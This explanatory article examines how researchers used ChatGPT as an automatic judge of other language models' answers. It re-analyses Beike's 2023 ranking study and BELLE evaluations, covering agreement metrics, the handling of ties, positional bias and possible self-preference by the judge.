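# Using ChatGPT to judge instruction-following models in place of human raters

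## What it means to have ChatGPT grade another model's answers

Chatbot developers need to know whether one version of a model answers people better than another, but most of what people ask has no answer key. Developers usually paid people to read and score the responses. Early in 2023, several research groups began using ChatGPT instead. They gave it an instruction and one or more responses, asked for a score or a preference, and used the output as they would have used a person's judgment. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a name still in use.

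A *judge* is a language model prompted to score, compare or rank models' responses. A *candidate* is a model whose responses the judge reads, and a *rater* is a person who does the same work as the judge. "ChatGPT" means the GPT-3.5 chat model of 2023, which researchers usually reached through an interface named gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 was a separate, stronger model. Researchers now use much newer judges, but the basic set-up has changed little.

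### Instruction-following models and their raters

A raw language model continues text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, to predict the next word on a large body of internet text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) points out that this is a different task from doing what a user wants. Given the line "Write a short story about a frog", a raw model might continue with more writing exercises. An instruction-following model is trained further to treat the line as a request, so it writes the story.

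Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this. Contractors first wrote good responses to sample instructions, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several responses to the same instruction, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which response they would prefer. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further to write responses that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

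The instructions that customers sent to these models were mostly open-ended. Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 11.2% for brainstorming, while only about 18% asked for classification or question answering. One of their example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and two good answers might have no ideas in common. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) write in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* that brainstorming responses "lack clear standards for judging response quality".

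OpenAI had about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, give each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or followed a constraint in the instruction. To collect comparisons quickly for training, OpenAI showed raters four to nine responses at once and had them rank the responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per instruction. The main results were win rates, the share of comparisons that a candidate wins. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, give or take 3 points.

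Human verdicts of this kind are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of contractors 77.3% of the time, rates they considered quite high for such a complex task. The raters had not written the instructions themselves and could only guess at what the users who wrote them had meant. Their verdicts also depended on the guidance OpenAI gave them, which was to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The "human preference" that a judge is meant to match therefore depends on who the raters were and what they were told to look for.

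### Why counting shared words fails

Researchers had cheap automatic scores before ChatGPT. The best known, ROUGE and BLEU, come from work on summarization and translation and measure how many words or word sequences a response shares with a reference answer. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1 is the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the response.

Suppose the instruction is "How can I fall asleep faster?" and the reference answer is "Avoid coffee after noon and keep the bedroom dark." One candidate answer is "Skip caffeine late in the day and block out light at night." It gives the same advice but shares only "the" and "and" with the reference, so it scores 2 out of 9 words, or 0.22. Another candidate answer, "Drink coffee after noon and keep the bedroom bright," gives the opposite advice but scores 7 out of 9, or 0.78.

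Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU have long been known to match human ratings of dialogue poorly. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that removing function words and punctuation weakened BLEU's match with human ratings of chat replies, so part of that match had come from words that carry little meaning. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) gave the likely reason for the weak match, which is that many valid replies share few or no word sequences with the reference. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) again found that overlap scores diverged from the judgments of both people and language models.

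A November 2026 result gives a sense of scale. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, had two AI models independently write reference answers to the same questions about novels, and a third model gave both sets high marks. On ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, the two references overlapped by only 0.20. The answers of the question-answering system under test overlapped with the references by 0.16, although a judge found 83% of them consistent with the references. There is very little room between 0.16 and 0.20 in which to tell a good answer from a bad one. (AI models did all of the writing and grading here, so the result concerns wording more than human taste.)

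In a larger test, *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five small models' answers to 11,528 open-ended Reddit questions against the replies people had posted. The models' ROUGE-L scores ranged from 16.7% to 21.8%, while answers taken from a different question still scored about 12%. The top-ranked model changed when BLEU counted sequences of up to four words instead of single words. Three language-model judges easily told real answers from mismatched ones, but they also separated the five models only weakly, possibly because the models were close in quality.

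In an early test on news summaries, ChatGPT agreed with human scores better than word overlap did. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, compared each method's ranking of the summaries with the human ranking by Spearman correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, averaged 0.192. ChatGPT, asked for a score from 0 to 100 and shown no reference, averaged 0.425, which is still far from 1. Wang and colleagues add that ROUGE can do very well, and ChatGPT may lose its advantage, on data sets whose creation depended heavily on the reference answer.

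### Why ChatGPT looked attractive

The most obvious reason to use ChatGPT as a judge was its low price. OpenAI made ChatGPT available to other people's programs on March 1, 2023 (The Decoder, 2023). OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists a price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one), a tenth of what its earlier GPT-3.5 models cost. If an instruction, a response and a verdict total 500 tokens, one judgment costs a tenth of a cent and 10,000 judgments cost $10.

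*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported that a ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about thirty times cheaper than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit for testing training methods, claimed that pairwise comparisons by models such as GPT-4 were 45 times cheaper than those by crowd workers. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and a team that changes its model every few days cannot wait for a new round of human rating each time.

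Gilardi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT labeled text more consistently than human annotators. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at its default setting and 97% at a less random one, compared with 79% for trained research assistants and 56% for crowd workers. But their task was sorting tweets and news articles into categories from a codebook, which is much more constrained than deciding which of two stories is better. Consistent labels may also be wrong. On the simplest question, whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT matched the research assistants' labels 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the data set.

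Zheng and colleagues also gave a more theoretical reason to trust such models as judges, arguing that they "already exhibit strong human alignment" because developers often train them with RLHF. OpenAI's earlier work offers some support, since it showed that a model can learn to predict human preferences fairly well. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters' rankings and tested them on other raters' rankings, the reward models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which raters agreed with each other. But RLHF trains a chat model like ChatGPT to write responses that people like, rather than to score responses as a reward model does, so whether it can also recognize good responses from other models needs its own test. *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content* (Ji, Gong and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this, found ChatGPT's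 rankings consistent with human rankings "to a certain extent".

### The three judging formats

A researcher can ask a judge to evaluate responses in several ways. In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees one response and gives it a score. In *pairwise comparison*, it sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *list ranking*, it sees several responses and puts them in order. The samples below use the sleep question from above.

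| Format | Sample input | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer grading | Instruction: "How can I fall asleep faster?" Response: "Skip caffeine late in the day and block out light at night." Score the response from 1 to 5. | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | The same instruction, with response A ("Skip caffeine…") and response B ("Drink coffee…"). Which is better, A or B, or is it a tie? | A |
| List ranking | The same instruction, with responses 1 to 5. List the numbers from best to worst. | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 |

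Any of the three formats can include a *reference answer*, a correct or exemplary answer that the judge sees beside the response. The formats produce different kinds of data, but a researcher can convert some into others. Scores for five responses give a ranking, usually with ties, and a ranking of five responses gives ten pairwise verdicts. Choosing a format is part of designing the prompt.

### Measuring agreement between judge and raters

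The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the judge and the rater give the same verdict. If they both compare 100 pairs of responses and agree on 70, the agreement rate is 70%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Say the rater picks A on 40% of the pairs, B on 40%, and calls a tie on 20%, while the judge never calls a tie and picks A and B half the time each. If the two verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still match on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 40% of pairs. *Cohen's kappa* removes this part. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

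kappa = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when one candidate is much stronger than the other. If the judge and rater each prefer the stronger candidate 80% of the time and never call a tie, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.06.

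For rankings, the usual measure is *Spearman correlation*, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose raters put five responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the responses are one place out, and the third is where it should be. The formula squares these differences and adds them up, which gives 4, and then, for *n* responses without ties, computes

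1 − (6 × 4) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

In this example, the judge picked the wrong winner despite a high correlation of 0.8, and the winner may be all that matters to someone deciding which model to release. *Top-1 consistency* is the share of prompts on which the judge and the raters put the same response first, so this prompt counts as a miss.

How a study combines scores across prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish two methods. One computes a correlation for each source text and averages the results, while the other pools all the scores and computes a single correlation. With pooling, a judge can achieve a higher correlation by detecting that some prompts drew better responses than others, even if it cannot rank the responses to any single prompt.

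ChatGPT and human raters can report the same win rate while disagreeing on most comparisons. For example, both might find that a candidate won 60 of 100 comparisons. If they agreed on only 20 of those wins, they gave opposite verdicts on the other 80 comparisons.

The baseline for all of these measures is *human-human agreement*, the rate at which raters agree with each other on the same items. A judge that agrees with people on 70% of comparisons is doing about as well as another person would if people agree with each other on 73%, but it is making a lot of mistakes if they agree on 95%. Even a judge that reaches the human level on average could make errors that all lean the same way, for example towards longer responses, and collecting more verdicts from it would not cancel them out.

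## The 2023 experiment comparing ChatGPT's rankings with human rankings

The finding that ChatGPT's rankings matched human rankings "to a certain extent" came from a single experiment at Beike, a Chinese property company, in March 2023. Ji et al. collected five models' responses to each of 3,000 prompts, had ChatGPT and their own colleagues rank the responses, and compared the rankings. They called the study preliminary. Their paper leaves out several details, some of which can be worked out from the numbers it reports.

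### Earlier tests on translations and summaries

Ji and colleagues cited two studies as evidence that ChatGPT could evaluate text. In one, *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked several OpenAI models to score translations from 0 to 100, one passage at a time, and averaged the scores for each translation system. For every pair of systems, they checked whether the averages favored the same system as professional annotators did. The model text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, agreed with the annotators on 88.0% of the pairs, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier metric.

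Ji and colleagues credited this record to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT reached only 81.0% with the same prompt. It reached 87.2% when the prompt asked for one of five quality labels instead of a number, so whether ChatGPT beat the earlier metrics depended on the wording of the prompt.

Kocmi and Federmann also warned that the scores were not reliable enough for judging individual passages. When text-davinci-003 had no human translation for comparison, it gave 79.9% of the translations a score of 95. The averages still put 86.1% of the system pairs in the right order, because small differences add up over many passages. *CUS-QA* (2025) reports a similar gap for a newer judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on question-answering systems. Its scores correlated with human scores at above 0.95 across whole systems in most conditions, but at only about 0.6 to 0.8 on single answers. Ji and colleagues set ChatGPT the harder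 task, since they compared its rankings with human rankings one prompt at a time.

In the other study, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on news summaries from the SummEval data set. Its average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.425, compared with 0.385 for the best earlier metric. But on a second set of news summaries, ChatGPT's best prompt reached only 0.504, while BARTScore, a metric that uses a smaller language model, reached 0.650. Wang and colleagues warned that the results were sensitive to the prompt. On short stories, for example, asking for a score from 0 to 100 gave a correlation of 0.507, but adding a reference story to the same request lowered it to 0.411.

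### The prompts, models and raters

Both earlier studies had ChatGPT look at one text at a time. Ji and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also rank several responses to the same prompt. Their 3,000 prompts were in Chinese and fell into six categories:

- **NLP tasks** (600 prompts) were standard language-processing exercises, such as deciding whether two sentences about a consumer credit service mean the same thing.
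- **Brainstorming** (611) included questions like how to overcome anxiety.
- **Generation** (605) asked for longer pieces of writing, such as a business-style interview about turning a problem into an opportunity.
- **Open QA** (584) asked factual questions, such as which substance in egg yolk is essential for memory.
- **Math** (106) consisted of word problems. In one, the reader has to work out how many of 62 balloons are red and how many are yellow.
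- **Code** (494) asked for programs, such as one that lists every three-digit number with no repeated digits that can be made from 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The five models that answered every prompt were ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, the 176-billion and 7.1-billion-parameter versions of Bloomz, and InstrLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that Ji and colleagues had trained. Bloomz is a multilingual model whose training data included a fair amount of Chinese.

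The raters were 129 colleagues, 90% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Three of them independently ranked the five responses to each prompt, and the average of their rankings became the human ranking. Thirty experienced software developers handled the code prompts.

ChatGPT ranked the responses in two ways. In what Ji and colleagues called "one-by-one" ranking, a form of single-answer grading, it saw one response at a time and scored it from 1 to 5, and the five scores determined the order. The prompt defined only the lowest score, a 1, which was for responses that did not meet the instruction's requirements. In "one-for-all" ranking, a form of list ranking, ChatGPT saw the instruction and all five responses together and returned the responses' numbers in order of quality. The researchers told ChatGPT to give no explanation in either case.

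### The results

Ji and colleagues measured agreement by Spearman correlation and by top-1 consistency.

| Category | Spearman, single-answer grading | Spearman, list ranking | Top-1, single-answer grading | Top-1, list ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP tasks | 0.303 | 0.353 | 60.5% | 45.3% |
| Brainstorming | 0.627 | 0.614 | 82.2% | 38.0% |
| Generation | 0.801 | 0.624 | 74.5% | 26.1% |
| Open QA | 0.434 | 0.378 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
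| Math | 0.349 | 0.513 | 59.4% | 43.4% |
| Code | 0.485 | 0.532 | 70.4% | 36.4% |
| Overall | 0.532 | 0.501 | 68.4% | 34.8% |

A judge picking one of the five responses at random would match the raters' favorite 20% of the time. Every top-1 figure in the table is above that, and with 3,000 prompts, the overall figures are not due to chance. The math results are much less certain because they come from only 106 prompts, which gives the 59.4% figure a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

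ChatGPT agreed with people most on writing and brainstorming, and least on the standard language exercises, math and factual questions. Ji and colleagues gave two possible reasons. All five models may have responded poorly to the harder prompts, making it hard to tell which response was best. Judging the responses may also take knowledge and reasoning that ChatGPT lacked. If the responses were hard to tell apart, the human raters should have disagreed with each other too, and a low correlation would not reflect a weakness in ChatGPT.

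### No human baseline

Ji and colleagues had three independent rankings for every prompt, so they could have measured how well the raters agreed, but they did not report a figure. Without one, it is impossible to say whether a correlation of 0.30 on NLP tasks is poor or close to the best anyone could do.

Even with such a figure, the comparison would need some care. When three people's rankings are averaged, their individual errors partly cancel out, so a judge usually matches the average better than it matches any one of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that it is therefore unfair to compare a judge's agreement with a pooled human label to the agreement between individual people. Suppose that any two raters' rankings correlate at *r* and that the judge's ranking correlates at *j* with each rater's. Its correlation with the average of three raters is then roughly

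*j* × √(3 / (1 + 2*r*))

If *r* is 0.5 and *j* is 0.43, this comes to 0.53, the same as ChatGPT's overall result. Someone who compared 0.53 with 0.5 would conclude that the judge agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, when in fact it agreed with them less well. (The values of *r* and *j* are made up, since the real ones are unknown.)

The choice of raters can matter even more. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a newer judge score the SummEval summaries, which both experts and crowd workers had rated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowd workers' ratings. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so they were not answering at random. The experts' ratings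 predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. Beike's raters were mostly university-educated employees of one company, and another group might have given ChatGPT a different result.

### What a correlation of 0.53 could mean

The five models differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Human raters scored ChatGPT highest on average, with text-davinci-003 a clear second. InstrLLM did better overall than the larger of the two Bloomz models. ChatGPT scored itself only slightly higher than text-davinci-003 and InstrLLM, which it rated about equally, and it scored both Bloomz models far lower.

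Imagine a judge that can tell only these two groups apart. It gives a 5 to ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and InstrLLM, and a 2 to both Bloomz models. Suppose people rank the responses in this order:

1. ChatGPT
2. text-davinci-003
3. InstrLLM
4. Bloomz (176 billion parameters)
5. Bloomz (7.1 billion parameters)

The judge's Spearman correlation with this ranking is 0.87 when tied responses share the average of the places they occupy. If the judge had to rank all five responses and guessed the order within each group, the correlation would still average 0.75. Both figures are well above ChatGPT's overall correlation of 0.53, so that result does not show that ChatGPT could distinguish one good response from another.

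Developers usually need that finer distinction because they are comparing two versions of the same model. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 struggled to compare summarization systems of similar quality, and that their agreement with people fell as the summaries got better. So a judge that passes a test like Beike's may do worse at comparing two versions of the same model.

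The top-1 figure of 68.4% also lacks a baseline, though it looks like stronger evidence. Since people liked ChatGPT's responses best on average, a rule that always picked ChatGPT's response would have matched the raters' favorite on many prompts, but Ji and colleagues do not say how many. If it was more than 68.4%, the rule would have done better than ChatGPT did as a judge.

Pooling scores across prompts can inflate a correlation, but it probably did not do so here. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a large test of GPT-5 as a judge, in which the correlation was 0.47 with pooled scores but 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they pooled. But their raters ranked the responses rather than scoring them, and the ranks 1 to 5 average 3 on every prompt, so there were no differences in average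 human rank between prompts that could inflate the correlation.

### Ties at the top

A judge that scores five responses from 1 to 5 often gives its top score to more than one of them. Ji and colleagues do not report how they handled these ties, and the choice can greatly change the top-1 figure. For example, the two-group judge gives a 5 to three responses, including the raters' favorite. Its top-1 consistency is 100% if a tie for first place counts as a hit, 33% if ties are broken at random, and 0% if a tie counts as a miss.

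*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows how much measured agreement can depend on whether ties count as agreement. The paper compares GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses with the scores, from 1 to 5, that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same responses. The Llama model gave the response GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and a higher or equal score in 92.6%.

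All the top-1 rates in Ji and colleagues' table correspond to whole numbers of prompts, such as 2,051 out of 3,000 for single-answer grading overall. Ji and colleagues therefore seem to have counted each prompt as a full hit or miss, with no partial credit for ties. They may have counted every tie as a hit, counted every tie as a miss, or let the computer pick a winner. If it picked whichever response came first in the file, the result would have depended on the order in which they stored the models.

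Ties may have raised ChatGPT's top-1 consistency on brainstorming. Its Spearman correlation was lower on brainstorming than on generation (0.627 against 0.801), but its top-1 consistency was higher (82.2% against 74.5%). In a later paper on training data, Ji and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT tended to score brainstorming responses higher. More high scores mean more ties for first place, and if ties counted as hits, they would raise top-1 consistency without improving the ranking. This is a guess, and people may instead have had clearer favorites among the brainstorming responses.

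The Spearman figures contain a small discrepancy. For single-answer grading, averaging the category results, weighted by number of prompts, gives an overall correlation of 0.526 instead of the reported 0.532. The same calculation for list ranking gives 0.501, as reported. Ties could explain the difference. The Spearman correlation is undefined when a judge gives all five responses the same score, and Ji and colleagues may have left those prompts out. Excluding them would overstate the judge's agreement with the human rankings, though the effect here is tiny. Pooling the scores could also produce a mismatch.

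Newer models still produce many ties. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs it scored were tied. Its top score identified the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-5 was much better at telling responses apart when it compared two side by side. On a separate set of pairs, direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised agreement from 60.5% to 80.6%, with each tie counted as half right.

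### Why ranking all five at once did worse

ChatGPT's low rate of picking the raters' favorite in list ranking seems surprising given Landesberg's result, since it could compare the responses directly. Its Spearman correlation with the human rankings was nearly as high as with single-answer grading, but it picked the favorite only about half as often. The contrast was sharpest in generation, where the correlation was 0.624 but ChatGPT picked the favorite on only 158 of 605 prompts, compared with about 121 expected from random guessing.

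Ji and colleagues mainly blamed a limit on prompt length. Five long responses did not always fit into one prompt, so ChatGPT sometimes received truncated versions. Truncation could cause top-1 misses while leaving the correlation fairly high. For example, if the best response was also the longest and lost its ending, ChatGPT might have moved it from first to third place and left the others in the right order. The Spearman correlation for that prompt would still be 0.7, but the prompt would count as a top-1 miss. Current models accept far longer inputs, so a new study could avoid the problem.

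Truncation is probably not the whole explanation. On NLP tasks, math and code, list ranking had a higher Spearman correlation than single-answer grading, yet its top-1 consistency was 15 to 34 percentage points lower. Ties, which do not occur in a ranked list, may have inflated the top-1 figures for single-answer grading. If so, the gap between 68% and 35% would partly reflect the scoring rule and would not show that single-answer grading is the better method.

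The order of the responses in the prompt may also have affected ChatGPT's rankings. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng found that the models they tested had a strong positional bias when ranking options. The models also often preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the responses. If ChatGPT's own response always appeared in the same position, a bias towards another position would have lowered the top-1 figure on prompts where people liked ChatGPT's response best.

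### Warning signs in the paper

ChatGPT was both the judge and one of the candidates, and it gave its own responses the highest scores. Human raters also preferred ChatGPT's responses, and they saw a larger gap between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 than ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT had strongly favored itself, its gap would probably have been the larger one. The comparison does not rule out self-preference, however, because a scale that stops at 5 leaves a judge little room to score one good model far above another.

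The raters also had a possible conflict of interest, since they worked for the company that built InstrLLM. But they placed it below text-davinci-003 and rated it the worst of the five models on NLP tasks, so they do not seem to have favored it much.

ChatGPT's scores for InstrLLM are harder to explain away. It rated the small model about equal to text-davinci-003, while people saw a difference. Ji and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was "not meticulous enough" and missed details such as factual accuracy and ethics. The coarse scale may again be part of the reason, if ChatGPT gave a 4 or 5 to any response that was fluent and on topic. Another possible reason is that InstrLLM had learned to write like ChatGPT. Ji and colleagues do not say where its training examples came from, but they trained their next models on examples written by ChatGPT.

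Whatever the cause, this error matters more than its effect on the overall correlation suggests, because InstrLLM was the model the team was developing. If they had relied on ChatGPT alone, they would have concluded that InstrLLM had roughly caught up with text-davinci-003, but their colleagues' rankings showed that it had not.

Ji and colleagues also doubted that ChatGPT could check whether code ran correctly or whether a calculation was right. Single-answer grading matched the developers' favorite on 70.4% of code prompts, but ChatGPT could have achieved this without checking any code if the strongest model usually wrote both the best program and the most polished answer. Testing this would require polished answers that are wrong and clumsy ones that are right, which the experiment did not deliberately include.

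Despite these doubts, Ji and colleagues proposed several uses for ChatGPT's judgments. Its rankings could provide the first training examples for a reward model, or it could serve as the reward model itself, although they worried that a model trained this way might never surpass ChatGPT. They also suggested using it to find the categories in which a model performs poorly. The experiment offers little support for this last use, because it tested whether ChatGPT could rank responses to the same prompt, while finding weak categories requires comparing scores across different prompts. If ChatGPT gives higher scores to brainstorming than to math for the same quality of work, a model's average scores will make it look better at brainstorming even when it is not. The team nonetheless began comparing its own models by their average scores in each category later that month.

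## How that result came to justify using ChatGPT as the annotator

The Beike team first relied on ChatGPT's scores in a paper about training data. Ji and colleagues wanted to know how many examples a small model needs to follow Chinese instructions well, so they trained four versions of one model on different amounts of data and compared the responses. They write in an appendix that their previous work had shown ChatGPT's ranking preferences to be consistent with people's "to a certain extent", and continue, "So in this paper, we treat ChatGPT as an annotator as well". They did not compare the new scores with human ones.

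### The first BELLE test

Ji and colleagues named their models BELLE, for Bloom Enhanced Large Language model Engine. They trained four versions of the smaller Bloomz model from the ranking study, each on a different number of examples: 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million. The test had 2,210 instructions in 12 categories, each with its own judging prompt. Every prompt stated a criterion, seven gave ChatGPT a role to play, and nine referred it to a reference answer.

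| Category | Items | Role | Reference answer | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 200 | Math teacher | Yes | Same result as the reference |
| Code | 174 | Computer science teacher | Yes | Program runs and does what the task requires |
| Chain of thought | 197 | Logician | Yes | Logical and in line with common sense |
| Classification | 200 | None | Yes | Accurate classification |
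| Extraction | 194 | None | Yes | Results come from the text and fit the question |
| Open QA | 190 | None | Yes | Close to the reference |
| Closed QA | 189 | None | Yes | Accurate and drawn from the information supplied |
| Generation | 187 | Writer | No | Smooth sentences, on topic |
| Brainstorming | 190 | None | No | Helpful, truthful and not malicious |
| Rewriting | 200 | Writer | No | Same meaning, fluent |
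| Translation | 147 | Linguist | Yes | Same meaning, fluent |
| Summarization | 142 | Writer | Yes | Covers the key points |

On math, code and chain-of-thought items, which call for step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT could give only 0 or 1. In the other categories, it could also give scores in between. Ji and colleagues had ChatGPT score each response three times and averaged the scores, because its output varied from run to run. Each candidate answered each instruction only once, since they thought variation in the responses would hardly matter.

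ChatGPT had also written much of the material used to train and test the models it graded. The team showed it sample tasks, translated from Stanford's Alpaca project and adapted to Chinese culture, and had it produce more of the same kind. They used some of the output as test items and trained the models on the rest. Human annotators corrected ChatGPT's responses to the test items to make the reference answers.

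### What the ranking study had and had not tested

| | Tested in the ranking study | Assumed in the BELLE paper | Does the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Order of five responses to one prompt | Average scores from 0 to 1 | Partly |
| Judging prompt | General prompts without reference answers | Twelve prompts, nine with reference answers | Unknown |
| Candidates | Five models of very different quality | Four versions of one model | Mostly not |
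| Categories | Good agreement on writing, weaker agreement elsewhere | Equal trust in all 12 categories | Only for writing |
| Data | Models with varied training | Training and test data both written by ChatGPT | No |

The ranking study used ChatGPT's scores from 1 to 5 only to rank responses. If ChatGPT scored every response in one category too high by the same amount, that ranking and the gap between two BELLE models in the category would stay the same. But the error would distort comparisons between categories and any claim that a given score is good or poor in itself.

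Ji and colleagues concluded that 200,000 examples were the best amount for brainstorming, and that math and code remained poor however much data they added. If ChatGPT scored brainstorming leniently, as they suspected, scores may have started too close to the maximum to show further improvement. Even a comparison within one category depends on the size of the score differences, which the ranking study did not check.

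Nobody had tested the new judging prompts against human scores, and earlier work had shown that ChatGPT's agreement with people could change a good deal with the wording. The math prompt was probably an improvement, because ChatGPT now only had to compare the final result with a reference. In the ranking study, Ji and colleagues had doubted that it could check a calculation. With the code prompt, ChatGPT still had to guess whether a program would run and produce the right output by reading the program and the reference code.

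*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* shows that ChatGPT's accuracy can drop sharply when the systems it compares are similar. Across four aspects of quality, ChatGPT's scores favored the same summarization system as human experts in an average of 58.5 of 66 pairs. They agreed on only 7 of the 11 pairs that people had rated most alike, which is barely better than chance, compared with 51.5 of the other 55 (94%). The BELLE models shared a starting point and a source of training data, so at least the neighboring versions were probably more like the 11 similar pairs than the other 55.

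Newer judges still have trouble with close comparisons, and so do people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) compared four methods of gathering people's preferences by having human raters and three recent language models rank the resulting responses. The order of the methods depended on who did the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge with the most data, agreed with people on 53.7% of pairs. Two people agreed with each other on only 48.4%, in a small sample of 20 items, so the responses may have been too similar for anyone to rank reliably.

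Generation and brainstorming, the categories where ChatGPT had agreed with people most, made up 41% of the prompts in the ranking study but only 17% of the BELLE test. For most of the new test, then, the earlier evidence was weaker or did not exist. Reference answers may have partly compensated for this, but the team had no human scores to check.

A model trained on more of ChatGPT's writing may get better at following instructions, but it may also get used to the kinds of question ChatGPT tends to ask and learn to answer in ChatGPT's style. All three would raise its score on this test. The ranking study already gave reason for caution, because ChatGPT rated the team's own 7-billion-parameter model about level with text-davinci-003 and people did not. The BELLE models were the same size and came from the same team.

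### Setting math and code aside

The team partly changed its mind within weeks. In *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese*, Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023) cut the test to 1,000 items by removing near-duplicates, and moved math and code into a category called "others". They left this category out of their main results because open models did badly on these tasks, which could obscure the models' other abilities, and because ChatGPT was "not reliable enough" at judging them.

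In another paper from April, *A Comparative Study between Full-Parameter and LoRA-based Fine-Tuning*, the team (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2023) mentioned the same limitation but included both tasks in the average score over all categories. They also trained a model on 250,000 extra math examples and cited the higher math scores ChatGPT gave it as evidence that the training had worked.

Ji and colleagues also warned that a good result on a limited number of items did not show that a model had caught up with ChatGPT. In individual cases, they found that improvements in score did not match what users would experience, and they blamed the test set, which they thought covered too little. They thought ChatGPT's limited ability as a judge might also be hiding part of the gap between the model and ChatGPT.

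Their detailed scores support that suspicion. ChatGPT scored 0.824 overall and the team's best model 0.762, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on generation (0.984 against 0.971), rewriting (0.904 against 0.861) and classification (0.820 against 0.813). Scores this close to 1 left the judge almost no room to rate better writing higher.

The paper's sample responses from the same model are less impressive. When asked what a school paid for six boxes of table tennis bats, with eight sets per box at 9 yuan per set, the model answered 54 yuan instead of 432. When asked to sort a dog, a cat, a bird, a fish and a snake into two groups, it called the bird a mammal and, like ChatGPT, called the fish a reptile. A judge may well miss a mistake it makes itself, particularly without a reference answer.

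### Is 0.670 better than 0.652?

Many of the differences that Ji and colleagues interpreted were small. In one experiment, they added Chinese vocabulary to LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Chinese text. They then gave the extended and original versions the same instruction training. The extended version scored 0.670 and the original 0.652. They treated this as a real improvement but gave no margin of error.

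Assume that scores on single items have a standard deviation of 0.4. The paper does not report the true value, so this is only an assumption, but it is a plausible one for a scale from 0 to 1 on which many responses score near one end. The standard error, the typical amount by which an average would change with a different draw of test items, is then

0.4 / √1000 ≈ 0.0126

for one model. For the difference between two models, treated as independent, it is

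√2 × 0.0126 ≈ 0.018

The observed difference is also 0.018, or one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.017 to 0.053, so the original version could be slightly better.

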